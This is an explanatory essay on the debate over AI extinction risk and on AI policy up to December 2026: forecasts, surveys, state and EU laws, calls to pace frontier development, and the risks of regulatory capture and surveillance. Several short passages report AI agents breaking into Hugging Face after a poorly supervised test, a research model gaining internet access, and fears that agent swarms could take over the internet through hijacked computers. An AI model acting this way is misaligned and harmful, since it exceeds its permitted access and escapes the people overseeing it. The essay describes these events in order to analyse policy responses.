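Nvidia's Jensen Huang attacked these estimates in September. He called such forecasts "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and complained that they were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into (凤凰网, 2026, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*).

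Huang is right that no experiment or model produced the 10%, but that does not make the danger small, and he has no measurement showing that it is. Hinton's comparison with cars also assumes that the odds are known, when they are what people most want to find out. A safety engineer can roll a hundred cars and count the results, but nobody can run that test on humanity. Hinton's numbers are best read to mean that he takes the danger seriously. He would make this clearer by leaving out the percentage, since newspapers will treat any percentage as a forecast.

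### Should governments act on such numbers?

In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan, who counted that year's election deepfakes, argued that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither earlier cases nor an accepted theory. They also cannot show that their forecasts are accurate, because the event has never happened and almost any outcome would be consistent with a forecast of 1%.

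The two researchers argue that this matters for freedom because a government in a liberal democracy should justify restrictions with reasons that the people restricted could reasonably accept, and somebody's private estimate is not such a reason. Even a small probability can look decisive when the possible harm is very large. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify reading everyone's messages or closing every independent laboratory.

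Bengio does not think the lack of data is a reason to wait. He told Obsolete that it was "dishonest" to dismiss the risk as speculative, because nobody can collect statistics on past disappearances of humanity. He compared regulation to insurance and said he looked for measures people would not regret. "Dishonest" is unfair to critics who have thought about the problem and disagree. But looking for such measures answers part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection, because requiring companies to secure their models or report accidents would be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were zero. A worldwide ban on new models would be much harder to justify that way.

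### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor offer a broader alternative to the fear of superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that AI could have large effects, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades and under human direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a model can do and how quickly people put it to use. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came roughly 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. Unlike LeCun, whose main objection is that current methods will not produce superintelligence, they base much of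 their argument on how slowly institutions change.

They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings control over people. An AI system gets power only if someone gives it access to money, machines or information, and organisations can limit that access, monitor the system and keep the ability to stop it. The two researchers expect much of people's future work to be this sort of supervision.

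Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay in charge of AI. Whoever owns the systems will decide whom they serve, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider concentrated power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust more important than extinction. They therefore oppose policies that restrict powerful models to a few companies, and prefer to strengthen society's defences, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

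The comparison with electricity is weaker for software because a company can give an existing model access to its email in an afternoon, while factories had to move walls and machines. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, since attackers do not have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures. It took only one company's badly supervised test for agents to break into Hugging Face. But the incident also supports part of the argument, because ordinary access limits and monitoring could have stopped it.

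Governments can test Narayanan and Kapoor's theory before acting on all of it. If AI agents replace most of a ministry's staff in two years without new accidents or delays, adoption is much faster than the history of electricity suggests. If the ministry spends ten years rewriting its procedures and checking the agents' decisions, the theory is probably right about the speed of adoption. Either way, the minister could use the agents to watch political opponents.

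### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all critics of large language models, answered the pause letter within days in March 2023. They argued that it focused on imaginary future machines and ignored what companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media that reinforces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and make clear when content is machine-made.

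The complaint is both that fear of extinction makes the public care less about discrimination or surveillance, and that politicians, journalists and funders spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem. A company could benefit from either effect, because its managers would rather face a debate about machines in 2035 than a court case about workers or customers the company has harmed this year.

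Bengio told Obsolete that people do not have to choose between worrying about AI's present harms and worrying about extinction. He worked on ethical principles for AI, including the Montréal Declaration, before he worried about extinction, and the rules he wants would cover disinformation and human rights violations as well as loss of control. His career shows that one person can care about both, but it is weak evidence about the whole field. Obsolete's interviewer, Garrison Lovely, observed that many people who work on existential risk do not focus much on present harms.

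Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about different risks.

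Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The random assignment and large samples make this good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers worry less about other things.

The experiments did not test how years of warnings affect people or how institutions divide limited time between risks. Participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has been hearing these warnings for years. Participants could also give every risk the highest rating, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings a year has to divide them among the risks. If it spends four on superintelligence, only six remain for welfare algorithms, police cameras and everything else, even if its members are as worried about those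 as before.

Hoes and Gilardi's result therefore counts against the first claim but provides little evidence about the second. Researchers could test the second by counting parliamentary hearings, research grants and court cases on each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023. They would have to allow for ChatGPT, which increased politicians' attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time. A rise in hearings on discrimination would not rule out distraction, because the number might have risen more without the talk of extinction.

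## 2023 to December 2026: what was asked for and what was done

No leading company stopped work in response to the 2023 pause letter. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others then asked governments for binding rules, and by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for them too. By December three American states had passed laws, but Congress had not.

### The 2024 paper in *Science* and the laws that followed

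On 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI safety, 25 researchers including Bengio, Hinton and Russell published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* lists their demands. They wanted governments to give expert regulators far more money. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had 670 times as much. They also wanted companies to present "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system will not cause serious harm. Aviation and other industries already use them. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the company, so a regulator can reject a system because the evidence is weak, without having to prove that the system is dangerous. The researchers also wanted governments to be ready to license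 the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it.

The researchers also proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a set level of ability, and relax if progress slows. For example, a legislature could decide now that any model able to break into a well-defended network unaided must be protected by security that can stop a foreign state's hackers. No new vote would be needed when such a model appeared. This suits a technology that moves faster than legislatures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. But such rules depend on how ability is tested and who runs the test.

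In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds of this kind. Russell had asked for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and the break-in at Hugging Face supports his view. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed.

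Gillian Hadfield, another of the 25, wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No government has required this. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence. But it broke up the team days before the paper came out.

California came closest to the researchers' demands. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them liable in court for catastrophic harm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and LeCun opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder law a year later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe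 the three state laws that now exist.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, pay up to $1 million for a first violation |
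| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The 2024 paper called for companies to prove that a model is safe before selling it. California's and New York's laws instead require them to disclose what precautions they take. California counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so a swarm of agents that steals data from another company might not qualify on that ground.

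The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, two of the draft's backers introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)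 says the act would set national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because complying with differing state laws is costly and confusing. The cost is modest where the rules differ only in strictness, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, but it is larger where states define an incident differently. However, a federal override passed before any strong federal rule would have removed the only American laws that voters had obtained.

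### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement warns of losses of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, as well as extinction. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* counted over 1,500 early signatories, including the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, also signed.

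Russell told reporters that this was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder. On his reading, it resembles the rule for new medicines, which cannot be sold until tests show they are safe. The second condition requires a public decision about whether people want the technology, which medicines do not need. This addresses the 2023 complaint about unelected technology leaders.

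Neither condition specifies who would judge whether it had been met. Hinton and LeCun still disagree about the danger, so if broad agreement means near-unanimity, a handful of scientists could block superintelligence forever. If it means a majority on an official panel, whoever appoints the panel decides the outcome. Public buy-in raises the similar problem of whose consent counts, since Americans might agree to build a system that would also affect Kenyans. No test can yet predict which training run will produce superintelligence. No country that is home to a leading AI company has adopted the prohibition.

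### Workers and their employers ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published the next appeal, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and passed on an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

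Nolan reports that, according to the experts, companies would ask to be restrained because none can credibly slow down alone. Suppose two companies each get a value of 3 if both slow down, because the technology is safer, and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. To reach 3, they need a rule that binds both and inspectors who can detect cheating. The letter called for governments to prepare those inspections in advance, since nobody could invent them in the middle of an emergency.

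Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thought the letter was too soft. He says some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and others put it above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if its engineers disagreed like that. His comparison has the same weakness as Hinton's car, because engineers can calculate the load on a bridge. Mowshowitz thinks the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures.

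In September the request became more urgent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that this time key staff still at the company publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning. Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could seize the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

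He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which bank supervisors sometimes get. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so there would have been little to do with the extra time. That is a fair point about research, but the pause letter had also asked for regulators, audits and liability rules, and Congress could have used three more years to put these in place.

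Sam Altman agreed with him within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the direction. But on 14 September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Korea Times. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described him and Congress in its headline as "not rushing to act". Two days after Trump's remark, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down, but she did not offer a new law.

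Trump's White House nevertheless hosted the companies on 29 September, when they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The accord recommends embedded evaluators, and the administration also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither step would be necessary if Trump believed his own word "hoaxes", but companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law. By late October, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a growing political liability.

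### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

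A fixed wait works against the kind of explosion that I. J. Good described. Suppose each generation of AI takes half as long to build as the one before: eight months, then four, two, one and so on. These times add up to 16 months, so in principle any number of generations could arrive by then. If developers must wait 75 days before using each new model to work on its successor, no more than about five generations can arrive in a year, however capable the models are. The rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. It also needs a definition of "use", because engineers ask models for help with almost everything.

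Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both companies have therefore shown that they can stop for days or weeks, but not that they would stop while a rival overtook them.

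On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would prove its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. They may be better received in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

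### Bengio asks workers to consider leaving

Bengio did not expect regulation to come in time. In an open letter published on 8 October (Bengio, 2026), he asked people at frontier companies to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He concluded that those who put safety first should leave. He rejected the argument that America must develop the technology before China, and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also admitted to "motivated reasoning" about his own research before 2023.

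He had spoken to the United Nations Security Council the week before, and he recalled the American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control. Bengio says that plan failed because neither side would be the first to leave the arms race. It also failed because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were running in other countries. China could object to Amodei's position on similar grounds, since he wants cooperation on safety together with continued limits on selling advanced chips to China.

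Resignations can work as refusal, as strikes did against Kapp, but they also remove the people best placed to refuse, such as engineers who could report a secret change to a model's loyalties. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have information and influence that outsiders lack, but he argues that the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model easily. VandeHei and Allen reported in December that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely, so at least some worried employees had stayed.

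Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and people. Canada and Germany have promised it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), more than twenty times the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute. This is the clearest case of governments funding something a pioneer had asked for. No one knows whether such AI can match the companies' systems.

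### What the largest companies admit

Most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model, and the appeals barely cover them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the top 100 and a random 100 from the next 900). They checked whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks that their expert panel had rated.

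Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the dangers, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000. Almost no company mentioned concentrated power, which the experts had ranked among the most severe. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

The study measures only what companies disclose. A company may manage a risk without reporting it, or report one and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out several leading developers, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers chose it in December 2025. Still, disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a law made them report the figures. Power is harder to report than emissions because companies have no comparable way to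 measure it.

### How remedies can cost freedom

Philip Torr of Oxford, a co-author of the *Science* paper, said one of his biggest immediate fears was government and industry using AI to control society. The paper's proposals would give governments more power over AI. He can consistently want both strong regulators and limits on them, but the limits have to be in the law.

**Licences.** Bengio conceded in 2023 that licensing and restrictions on openly releasing powerful models could give "dangerously excessive power" to those who control a few laboratories. A licence also gives power to the official who can withdraw it. In September 2025 the head of the US communications regulator hinted that television stations could face trouble over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days. A government that licensed AI companies could put the same pressure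 on one whose chatbot criticised the president.

Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories as a protection. A simpler one is to license anyone who passes published safety tests, forbid the regulator to consider the opinions a model expresses, and let companies appeal to a court. The regulator could then no longer stop a model for a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the tests. More laboratories would also qualify, which would increase the risk of accidents.

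**Limits on open models.** A ban on releasing large models would stop researchers and small companies from checking and adapting them. A narrower rule could ban only the release of models that independent testers find could help with serious attacks. This would protect nearly all open research, but the testers would have to be right the first time, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

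**Secret government tests.** A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But officials made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models that month, and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and Nolan said it had few rules and little transparency. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the public could not see how the framework worked.

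The government had a reasonable motive, because a model that is good at hacking can do harm on the day it is released. But if the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was suing them, as Anthropic was. Early access also lets the executive branch use a model for a month while courts, journalists and the opposition cannot.

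Congress could require published criteria, written reasons, and a deadline after which a company may release its model unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Inspectors could put dangerous details in a secret annex for a congressional committee. But once the criteria were public, companies would train their models to pass the tests, and foreign spies would learn what worries the testers. A judge might also need more than 30 days to understand the evidence.

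In October 2026, over 400 scientists proposed a compromise between secrecy and openness about AI accidents. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) says companies would tell an international body about every failure to contain an AI, and the body would eventually publish the reports. The delay would give victims time to repair their systems, but it would leave voters uninformed until then, so the rule needs a fixed time limit. Security researchers who find flaws in software commonly give its maker 90 days before publishing them.

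**Monitoring of users.** To stop someone from using its chatbot to design a disease, a company has to look at what users ask. Records of those questions can also reveal a user's illness, faith or plans to protest, and they can remain after they have served their purpose. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted. The order lasted about four months.

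A company could instead run an automatic filter that looks only for a few grave dangers, delete everything the filter passes, and require a warrant before police see the rest. The filter would miss an attacker who spreads a hundred harmless-looking questions over several months, because no single chat would set it off. Biologists who work on vaccines would set it off, and would need a quick way to appeal. People who want privacy can now run an open model on their own computer. They would lose that option, at least for the strongest AI, if a government restricted open models and made companies monitor the others.

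### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. In a classic example from 1971, the economist George Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not approved any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. This protected the existing airlines from new competitors, and passengers paid more.

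David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks Amodei's plan would do the same for AI. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

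Other critics object to the coordination. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that competition law must give way "so you can form a cartel". Rivals who agree not to improve their products too fast are restricting competition, whatever their reasons. Amodei helped the critics' case by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of it are legally difficult. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from his rules.

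LeCun has called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn of the dangers of AI while building it. Anthropic also stood to gain when it asked Congress to require embedded evaluators of everyone, because it had already begun working with them.

Critics can also point to a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it could show a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

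Supporters of rules reply that a proposal can benefit its author and still be right. Hinton, Russell and Bengio have no frontier company to protect, and they asked for stricter rules than Amodei's two years before he did. The cost to small companies depends on the threshold. New York's law applies only to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $10 million is less than 2% of that revenue. Safety advocates also fear models that anyone can download and alter, so exempting small adapted models protects competition but leaves that danger in place.

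The cartel charge is harder to answer, since the companies would be agreeing to hold back. A government could set the speed limit after a public process, so that rivals didn't have to negotiate it, and bar them from discussing prices or customers in any safety talks. This would be slower than a private agreement, and it would intentionally give the companies less control over the result.

Amodei's November essay answers some of the objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on all three. Mowshowitz agrees with him on states and lawsuits, but considers even Anthropic's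 safety standards woefully inadequate. The essay is much less binding than a bill, so lawmakers should compare it with the text Anthropic's lobbyists bring them in 2027.
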